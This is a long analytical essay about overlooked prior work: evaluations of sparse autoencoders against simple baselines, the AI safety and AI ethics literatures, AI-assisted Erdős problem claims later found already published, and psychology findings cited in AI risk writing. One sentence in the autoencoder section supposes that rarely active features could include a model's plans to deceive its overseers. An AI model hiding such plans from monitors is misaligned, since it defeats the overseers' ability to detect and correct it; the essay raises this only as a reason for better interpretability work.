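For more than a year after the 2023 papers, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations and how sensible their features looked. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post by members of Kantamneni's team, notes that few studies had rigorously compared them with standard methods on a useful task. When such comparisons appeared in 2025, sparse autoencoders performed poorly.

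*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two tasks on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The first was detecting whether a text contains a given concept. The second was steering, which means changing the model's activations as it writes so that the concept appears in the output. Another language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, based on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a text without the concept gets 0 even if its other two ratings are both 2. An ordinary average would give that text 1.33.

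For steering, asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations of texts with the concept and those of texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the rival methods could learn each concept from up to 144 labeled examples, whereas the autoencoders had been trained without labels and relied on machine-written descriptions of their features. A wrong description would count against the autoencoder even if the feature itself worked well. Geiger and Potts, whose earlier work the reader had found missing from causal scrubbing, both took part in this study.

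Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders help with probing. For each of 113 datasets, they had a simulated user choose whichever of several ordinary methods did best on one part of the data, then tested that choice on another part. They then repeated the process with probes built from autoencoder features among the options. With plenty of data, the user chose the new probes for 14 of the datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected the autoencoders to do better under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels, but found no improvement on average there either. On eight further test sets whose texts differed systematically from the training texts (some were in another language), the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

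An early version of the results, posted on LessWrong, was more hopeful. In its title, the answer to what such probes are good for was "Absolutely something!" The two lead researchers, who sign the post as Subhash and Josh, later changed the title and added that the results were now "substantially more negative". They changed their conclusion after improving their baselines and finding that ordinary logistic regression worked just as well, even in the case studies that had excited them most.

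Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, they fixed all the directions at random, so the program could learn only when to use each one. In another, they kept the part that determines when a direction becomes active at its random starting values. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as the normal ones.

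| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatic descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, since the direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Up to 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) can therefore come from training. High scores for this version may show that a modest amount of learning is enough, rather than that learning is unnecessary.

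An experiment with artificial data avoids that ambiguity, because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues generated lists of 100 numbers, each a mix of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover the directions. To reflect real models, whose features differ greatly in frequency, they made some directions occur in one list out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all from among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. If real models are similar, safety researchers would be most likely to miss features that are rarely active, which might well include a model's plans to deceive its overseers.

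The main evidence on the other side comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe their study as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They took labels from the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches between a label and a feature. Using these matches, autoencoders steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, but not as well as prompting.

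However, the LoRA score in that comparison comes from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange labels than it had before, and Jørgensen and Hansen think the model may simply understand these labels better, so LoRA might have improved with them too. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. The study shows that bad labels explain part of the poor result in 2025, but not that autoencoders beat the alternatives under equal conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

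*The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar account of the period, in which attempts to use such feature maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

### Whether earlier researchers had seen this coming

NLP researchers had been through a similar episode with probes. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics soon noticed that many probing studies lacked proper baselines. In experiments published in 2018 and 2019, some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Similarly, in a 2018 paper also called "Sanity Checks", Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some kinds of saliency map for image networks barely changed when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Olah chose a new name for his approach amid such doubts about saliency maps.

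So the test that Korznikov and colleagues ran in 2026 was at least eight years old, and anyone who knew the literature on probes would have thought of it in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in October 2024, three months before *AxBench*, that many of the old objections to probes also apply to sparse autoencoders. Casper had also complained in 2023 that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and ran too few tests on real tasks.

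The older studies gave reasons to run a comparison with random or simple baselines, but none of these people predicted the outcome. Nobody could have concluded from experiments with word embeddings in 2018 that prompting would steer a 2024 language model better than a sparse autoencoder would.

The researchers who pioneered this work in 2023 had cited the history of their method. But the warnings they needed, about how to evaluate methods of this kind, were in the literature on probes and saliency maps, which someone tracing the history of sparse coding has no reason to read. Counting citations as Robinson and Goodman did would not detect this gap. Their measure counts only studies of the same question as relevant, so the 2023 papers could still score well.

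### Replies to the charge

One defense is that the new work differs in scale and purpose. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain cells in the visual cortex, and Arora and colleagues wanted to separate the meanings of words. The researchers of 2023 and 2024 wanted to find out what a deployed AI system represents, and within about a year they had extended the method from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The earlier papers could not have shown whether it would work on models that large. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of this defense. They say that the work on induction heads went beyond what NLP researchers had found about single attention heads, and they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

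This defense gives a good reason to repeat an experiment on a new model, but not to evaluate the results without a control group.

Others defend ignorance of the literature. People who don't know how a field usually thinks may find a better way to put the question, and two groups with different vocabularies may notice different things. One commenter told Casper that it wasn't necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names, and that academics always complain about missing citations. Casper answered that he objected to the confusion and redundant work that followed, not to the missing citations themselves. In another reply he granted that a new framing can be productive, but did not think this made it good in general. He wrote that the community's work on superposition had created "generational confusion" and insularity. He also thought safety researchers had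 done much unproductive work on toy problems because they didn't understand that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis or something like it.

There is also a mathematical argument for independent attempts. Suppose that any one approach to a problem takes ten years on average to succeed. If the chance of success is the same every month, ten independent teams will on average see the first success after one year. If every approach takes exactly ten years, the other nine teams save no time. The argument for many fresh starts depends on the first case, where a team that has worked for nine years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that has worked for a day. It therefore assumes that accumulated knowledge does not improve a team's chances, which is what the two sides disagree about.

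Researchers also don't need to be ignorant of earlier work to make an independent attempt. Reading it lets them deliberately choose a different direction instead of risking repeating the old one by accident. It may also draw everyone toward the same ideas, but that seems a smaller problem than working for a year without the right baselines.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are further apart than interpretability researchers, who at least complained about one another. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers tend to focus on dangers from more capable systems. Both groups advise governments and companies on which risks matter.

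Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured part of this separation in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), with a network analysis of papers from major machine learning and NLP conferences. Most co-authors belonged to the same community, and a small share of the papers accounted for most of the links between the two communities. Co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom, since a researcher may know the other literature well without ever writing a paper with anyone from that field. But co-authors are one of the main ways researchers hear about work outside their specialty, so if only a few people connect the two fields, losing them would make each field less likely to hear about the other's work.

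In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. They collected 1,770 ethics papers, all from the two main conferences on the subject, and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of selected laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They used the titles and abstracts to identify topics, risks and proposed remedies. Ethics researchers write more about injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers about risks that future capabilities might bring. But both groups are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

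On the topics they share, the two communities could repeat each other's work without knowing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that if the communities merely coexist, researchers in one may "rediscover" concepts from the other without citing or learning from it. They did not count any such cases, and because they compared topics and not references, they can't tell whether a safety paper on transparency cites the ethics papers on transparency. Some of the overlap could also come from using the same word for different things. If a safety researcher uses "transparency" for the ability to inspect a network's activations, and an ethics researcher uses it for a company's duty to disclose how it makes decisions, neither is repeating the other.

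Some of the measured difference may also reflect how the papers were selected. Ethics papers were chosen because they appeared at a particular conference, and many of the safety papers because they came from a particular laboratory or person. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because these usually lack the necessary data, although they note that safety researchers often discuss their latest work there.

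## Erdős problems that had already been solved

In mathematics, people have counted such rediscoveries. A mathematical problem usually has an exact statement, so anyone who finds an older proof of the same statement can show that a new proof repeats it. The best record concerns the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Since 2025, AI companies and amateurs have used language models to try to solve these problems. Several times they announced a solution as new, and others then found an earlier one in print.

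### What "open" means on Bloom's list

Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, sometimes with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which had been answered, and in early 2023 he began a list. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he meant it for his own use and put it online for convenience.

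On each open problem's page, Bloom warns that the status reflects his current belief and that there may be papers he doesn't know about. He asks readers to search the literature themselves before putting much effort into the problem. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Nobody knows what share of published solutions such searches find.

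The word "solved" is also inexact, and Bloom calls it partly a matter of taste in a February 2026 message in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2026). For example, a proof that a statement holds for all sufficiently large numbers leaves only a finite calculation, but that calculation may be too long for any computer.

Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved". Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody found or verified the proof.

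### The announcement of October 2025

In autumn 2025 Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, and it returned a reference to a paper with the solution. Scientific American reports that he then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to look for lost solutions to other problems. They found ten solutions and partial results on eleven more problems. In their own later account, they list ten partial results and, as the eleventh item, the correction of a misprint in problem 1041.

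Sellke announced this on social media with the careful phrase "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he personally hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post.

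So GPT-5 had found prior results rather than repeated them, and finding them is the best protection against repeating them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* points out that this is valuable where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms, and that the mathematician Terence Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in his field. But an analyst who believed Weil's post would have greatly overestimated what the model could do by itself, and might have repeated the mistake in a forecast of AI progress.

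Two months later, amateurs made a similar mistake. Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper, co-written by Erdős himself, that resolved the problem. Barreto admitted the error, said it was his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

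### Google DeepMind's count

Google DeepMind had already found the solution to problem 333 but had not yet published the finding. In December 2025 its researchers gave all 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, a program built on the company's Gemini model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. The other 200 were graded as follows.

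| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

In the first version of the paper, from January, Feng and colleagues classed five of the 13 solutions as apparently new. Aletheia found published solutions to another five problems. It produced proofs for the remaining three, but the researchers later found solutions to those in the literature. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones, so one of the five apparently new solutions evidently turned out to be a rediscovery too.

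On the later count, 9 of the 13 correct answers, or 69%, were already in print. The 69% overstates how often the program repeated earlier work, because in five of those cases it found the existing paper. Of the eight solutions it worked out itself, four, or 50%, were repetitions. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. The share could still rise if someone finds an earlier solution to any of the remaining four. Feng and colleagues think it quite plausible that people had found all of them before and not considered them worth publishing.

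The researchers once had nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as they found earlier work, first on their own and then with the help of outside experts who saw the results privately. They write that searching for earlier solutions and working out the intended meaning of each problem took more effort than any other step, including checking the proofs. If they had published as soon as they had confirmed the proofs, they would have claimed more than twice as many discoveries as they can now.

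The earlier work was easy to miss. Problem 1089 is answered by a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently did not know that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. People also found earlier work that made AI-assisted solutions to problems 281 and 1026 redundant.

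Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians very rarely publish redundant results like these. They think it happened so often here because the solutions were so simple that they would not have attracted attention if a person had found them. However, they give no figures for human work, and far more people look for an earlier proof after an AI company's announcement than after an ordinary paper on an obscure problem. The 50% therefore applies only to one program and a set of mostly neglected problems.

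### Proofs that a model may have memorized

A language model may reproduce an argument from its training data without indicating where the argument came from, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". When a person rediscovers a theorem, by contrast, we can usually ask whether they had read the earlier proof.

For the three rediscoveries in the first version of their paper, the researchers read Aletheia's logs, which record its intermediate reasoning, to check whether it had taken the solutions directly from the published papers. The logs can't rule out copying entirely, because the model could have absorbed an argument in training, either from the original paper or from another text that used it. Problem 397 is suspicious in this respect because olympiad questions and their solutions circulate widely online. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof program called Aristotle, later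 produced the same counterexample as Aletheia. The two models might have derived it independently, because it is simple, or learned it from the same source.

To exclude copying, a test has to use problems whose solutions were never public. The First Proof project used questions that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose solutions they had not posted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in the second round, at least one AI system received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. No system could have memorized those proofs. The systems may still have relied on published techniques, as nearly every mathematician does, so the referees also graded novelty and the accuracy of citations. The grading took thirty referees for 39 submissions and has to be repeated for every new system.

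### Correct proofs and new proofs

Much of the checking in AI mathematics uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Lean checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether someone has already proved it, so a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem would still pass today.

A correct proof can prove the wrong statement, as with the 50 answers in DeepMind's study. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its program had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems available in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were statements from seven problems. Four were clearly resolved. Two remain open because the program had settled only some of the parts or a variant, and whether the seventh was resolved depends on how one interprets the word "density".

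A theorem may be new even if important steps in its proof are not. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results from a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proof about packing balls in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The other proof showed that some groups (a basic kind of algebraic structure) cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a certain way, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

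Miller considers this plagiarism. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the paper and blames the company's publicity. The original announcement claimed that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. OpenAI reworded this claim, said it would update the paper, and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Nobody in the article says that the theorems were already known, so they are not repetitions as defined here. But a reader who believed the original claim would have credited the model with more of the work than it did.

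### How claims of novelty fared during 2026

Tao started a public wiki to record what AI tools had contributed to Erdős problems. It sorts the contributions by type, and a solution can change category when somebody finds an older paper. Some users of Bloom's site specialize in finding such papers. One of them, who goes by KoishiChan, has found earlier literature for many of the problems that people claimed to have solved with AI.

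In a January 2026 post, Tao wrote that in most previous cases of this kind, somebody had later found a solution in the literature. The post was about an exception, problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Barreto and Price had obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro and used Aristotle to verify it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution and found none. According to Tao, Erdős had misstated the problem, and people had worked out what he probably meant only a few months before, so earlier mathematicians had had little chance to solve it. Even so, Barreto says that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and Feng and colleagues consider it inspired by the work of the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

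Scientific American, citing Tao's wiki, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding existing literature. Reading that figure as 100 discoveries would repeat Weil's mistake of treating solutions found in the literature as new.

The first result whose novelty was hardly in doubt came on May 20, 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. The problem was famous and most experts had believed the conjecture, so specialists would almost certainly have known of a published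 disproof, whereas they could have missed a published solution to problem 333.

Tao's wiki is less useful for the later months. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), on September 4 the page still gave June 30 as the date of its latest data. Another survey, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), examines 50 claims about open problems, 14 of them connected with Erdős, but does not present them as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved.

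The totals on Bloom's list can't replace such a count.

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Not solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |

In nine months the number of solved problems rose by 145, but the number of unsolved ones fell by only 33 because Bloom kept adding problems. The 145 include problems solved by people, those solved by AI, those whose solutions somebody found in old papers, and possibly those that had already been solved when Bloom added them.

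### Epoch's 68 conjectures

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, published a test based on conjectures that are less likely to have an overlooked solution. Bloom had criticized the use of his whole list to measure AI, partly because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to known techniques. For the test, he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades.

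Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 stored mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A solution counted only if a separate program confirmed that it was a valid Lean proof of exactly the given statement or its negation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying settings. These further attempts accounted for most of the more than $220,000 spent.

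Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a model can't reproduce the solution of an open problem, because no complete solution exists in the literature. This assumes that the problem is open, which was false for ten problems on the same list in October 2025. Bloom's selection makes the assumption much more likely to be true, but neither Lean nor the spending limit provides evidence for it.

For some problems, published partial results offer a better check. The oldest problem that Astra solved, from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 0 to 15 in exactly one way. Erdős asked how small the largest number *N* in such a set can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For powers of two, *N* is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had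 found sets that reduced the ratio *N*/2ⁿ to about 0.22, and Astra's proof shows that it can be made as close to zero as one likes. Since 0.22 was still the published record, everyone who tried to improve on it must have missed any earlier disproof.

Comparing repeated attempts also gives some evidence about whether Astra was copying. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, and on a first inspection Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six. The four proofs of problem 126 also contained three distinct arguments. A model reciting one memorized proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time, so the variety is mild evidence that Astra was not doing this. The two disproofs of the 1931 problem were essentially the same, which could happen with or without copying.

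Adamczewski and Bloom avoid claiming that the solutions contain significant new ideas. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed, and experts need time to tell whether that is what happened.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half were unverified at release and that the manuscripts list only "OpenAI" as author. By publishing the number of problems attempted, OpenAI at least addressed the common complaint that AI companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

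Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so later readers should be able to see whether a claim of novelty has been removed.

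These reports give figures for errors and Lean proofs, but not for how many of the results had already been published. If a specialist needed one working day per family to search the literature for earlier versions, checking all 372 families would take about a year and a half. The specialist would also have to know every area from number theory to mathematical physics.

Outsiders also can't look for memorized proofs as DeepMind's researchers did. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether a prompt contained a hint or a reference. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises that, until OpenAI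 releases the model and others can repeat the results, claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go should be treated as unverified.

Press reports differ on how far outsiders have confirmed the results. Engadget writes that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs. According to International Business Times, the group said that the manuscripts include solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. Feng and colleagues had recommended in January that people always write mathematics papers themselves, even when the AI's text is entirely correct, because only a person can take responsibility for giving credit.

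The release has so far made little difference to Bloom's list. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 576 resolved and 645 unresolved problems on October 17, only 11 more resolved than in August. Most of OpenAI's results may concern other problems, or Bloom may not have accepted them yet.

### Why repetition is easier to detect in mathematics

Erdős's 1977 paper ended the discussion of problem 333 within hours, because nobody could object that it had used a different population or an older model. By contrast, a psychologist who finds an earlier experiment on the same question has to judge whether the participants, instructions and measurements were similar enough for the new experiment to count as a repetition, and colleagues may disagree.

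Bloom's list also gives every problem a number and a public page, which most research questions don't have. Somebody who finds an old solution knows where to report it, and everyone working on the problem will see it.

But even in mathematics, a literature search can prove only that a result is old, not that it is new. A solution may follow from a more general theorem that uses none of the problem's terms, or appear in a paper whose authors had never heard of the problem, like the 1981 remark that answers problem 1089. The solution to problem 728 has been considered new since January 2026 because people who are good at finding old papers looked for an earlier solution and found none.

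## Psychology and neuroscience findings used in AI risk analysis

AI risk analysts who borrow a finding from psychology or neuroscience usually can't check it themselves, so they rely on a textbook, a famous paper or a friend in the field. Specialists may have argued about the finding for years, or abandoned it since the textbook came out. An analyst can therefore take one side of a dispute without knowing there is one. The damage depends on what the analysis uses the finding for.

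### Two lists of biases

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a report called *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. One of his worries was that developers might deploy an AI system that nobody could stop, either because they didn't realize how powerful it was or because they wrongly thought it was safe. Without an established science for judging a system's power or safety, they would have to use intuition. Critch therefore listed *cognitive biases* (systematic errors of judgment) that could mislead them.

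| Bias | What people tend to do | Evidence in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimate their influence on an outcome | Meta-analysis of 53 experiments (1996) |
| Scope insensitivity | Value a large benefit hardly more than a small one | Four papers (1997–2004) |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue with a failing plan because they have invested in it | Two literature reviews and a study of software projects |
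| Mere-exposure effect | Like something more because it is familiar | Meta-analysis of 208 experiments (1989) |
| Optimism bias | Think they are at less risk than their peers | Two meta-analyses (2002 and 2007) and a brain study |

Psychology was then in a reproducibility crisis. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration had repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results had appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions. Critch knew about the crisis and tried to pick biases that had reproduced well.

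A prospective co-author asked Critch to remove the list because academic AI researchers would know too little about cognitive science, not because of doubts about the evidence. Critch took it out, but the co-author left the project anyway, and Critch later thought he should have put the material back. The worry was reasonable in one respect, because readers who don't know a field can't notice when a report misuses it.

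An earlier list had reached many people interested in AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) as a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He covers ten topics, and only scope insensitivity is also on Critch's list. He tells readers who suspect that the experiments were badly designed that researchers had already tried the obvious variations and found the results robust. He wrote this years before the large replication projects.

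Critch had more reason for caution, but much of his evidence came from meta-analyses done before the replication crisis, and a meta-analysis of published studies can repeat their errors. Suppose an effect is really 0.2 standard deviations, laboratories test it with 20 people per group, and journals print only significant results. With groups this small, a result must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. Every published study in the expected direction then overstates the effect at least threefold, and averaging 200 such studies doesn't remove the overstatement.

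Something like this seems to have happened with "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories repeated one version of the experiment in 2016, with 2,141 participants, they found an effect of 0.04. Ego depletion is on neither list, but before 2016 it would have passed a test that required only a large meta-analysis.

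### What happened when others repeated the experiments

*Anchoring* has held up best. When people estimate a quantity, a number they have just seen pulls their answer toward it. In a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and participants then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median answers were 25% and 45%. (Yudkowsky gives the lower number on the wheel as 15.)

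In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated 13 psychology findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. It included four anchoring questions, in which people saw a high or low number before estimating a quantity such as the population of Chicago. All four effects were larger than in the study the questions came from, at roughly one to two and a half standard deviations. Even at one standard deviation, a random person who saw the high number gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 76% of the time.

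However, the participants in Many Labs read true statements, for instance that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants, and could sensibly have treated these as hints. The project didn't test Yudkowsky's stronger claim that people can't ignore numbers they know to be irrelevant, like the one on the wheel.

Many Labs also tested the sunk-cost effect, which underlies escalation of commitment. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were about 0.3 standard deviations keener to go than those who imagined getting it free, which is close to the original result. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who paid would be keener than a randomly chosen person who didn't 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So the bias is real but weak, at least for football tickets. Critch's study of software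 projects is closer to the situation of an AI team deciding whether to abandon an unsafe design.

The *conjunction fallacy* also replicated, though less strongly. Participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and ranked statements about her by probability. According to Yudkowsky, 89% of 88 students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) cites 85% for the original experiment, probably from another version of it, and 58.1% for a later replication.

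In the replication, a small reward for the right answer lowered the error rate to 33%. Discussion with two other participants lowered it to 17.2%, but discussion with only one gave 34%, no better than the reward alone. Yudkowsky is right that incentives don't eliminate the bias. The improvement fits less well with his claim that people don't become any smarter because humanity's survival is at stake, since participants made this error less often when they were offered a small reward or discussed the problem with others. If a laboratory has several people check each forecast, the conjunction fallacy should be much less of a problem than the 89% figure suggests.

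Yudkowsky uses the *bystander effect* to help explain why so few people work on threats to humanity. He writes that people in larger groups are less likely to act in an emergency, and so is the group as a whole. In one of his examples, a student who appeared to be having an epileptic seizure got help 85% of the time when there was one bystander and 31% of the time when there were five.

This misdescribes the experiment, which John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Each participant sat alone in a room and heard the other students over an intercom, but those voices were recordings. The 31% is therefore the share of *individuals* who helped when they believed four others were listening. If five real bystanders each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The student with the seizure would then be about as likely to get help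 with five bystanders as with one.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples does support the collective claim. When participants sat alone in a room and smoke came in under the door, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three acted independently, at least one would report it 98% of the time, but someone did in only 38% of the groups, or three of just eight. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, with more than 7,700 participants, confirmed that individuals help less when others are present, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which are presumably the better comparison for a threat to everyone's life.

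Economists have disputed *scope insensitivity* for decades. In the study Yudkowsky describes, three groups said how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Other studies in his chapter found a weak response to scale rather than none. In one, people offered four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when the stated risk was 600 times higher.

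Critch's draft cites four papers on scope insensitivity. One of them, a 1997 paper by the economist Richard Carson, argues that most properly conducted surveys do find that people will pay more for a larger benefit. It is one of the main papers against general scope insensitivity, yet the draft uses it as evidence for the bias. Critch may well have known this and meant only that the paper discusses the effect, but a reader who trusts the citation will not learn that the effect is disputed.

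### What a bias can contribute to a risk estimate

Even when a bias is well replicated, an analyst can't infer from it how wrong a particular estimate is. Most of these experiments used students who had no stake in the questions they answered. Yudkowsky noted that there was not yet any experimental literature on how people think about existential risks. Nineteen years later, Davies and Roy-Stang were still mostly proposing experiments, such as asking some people whether Meta will develop artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) this century, and others whether anyone will.

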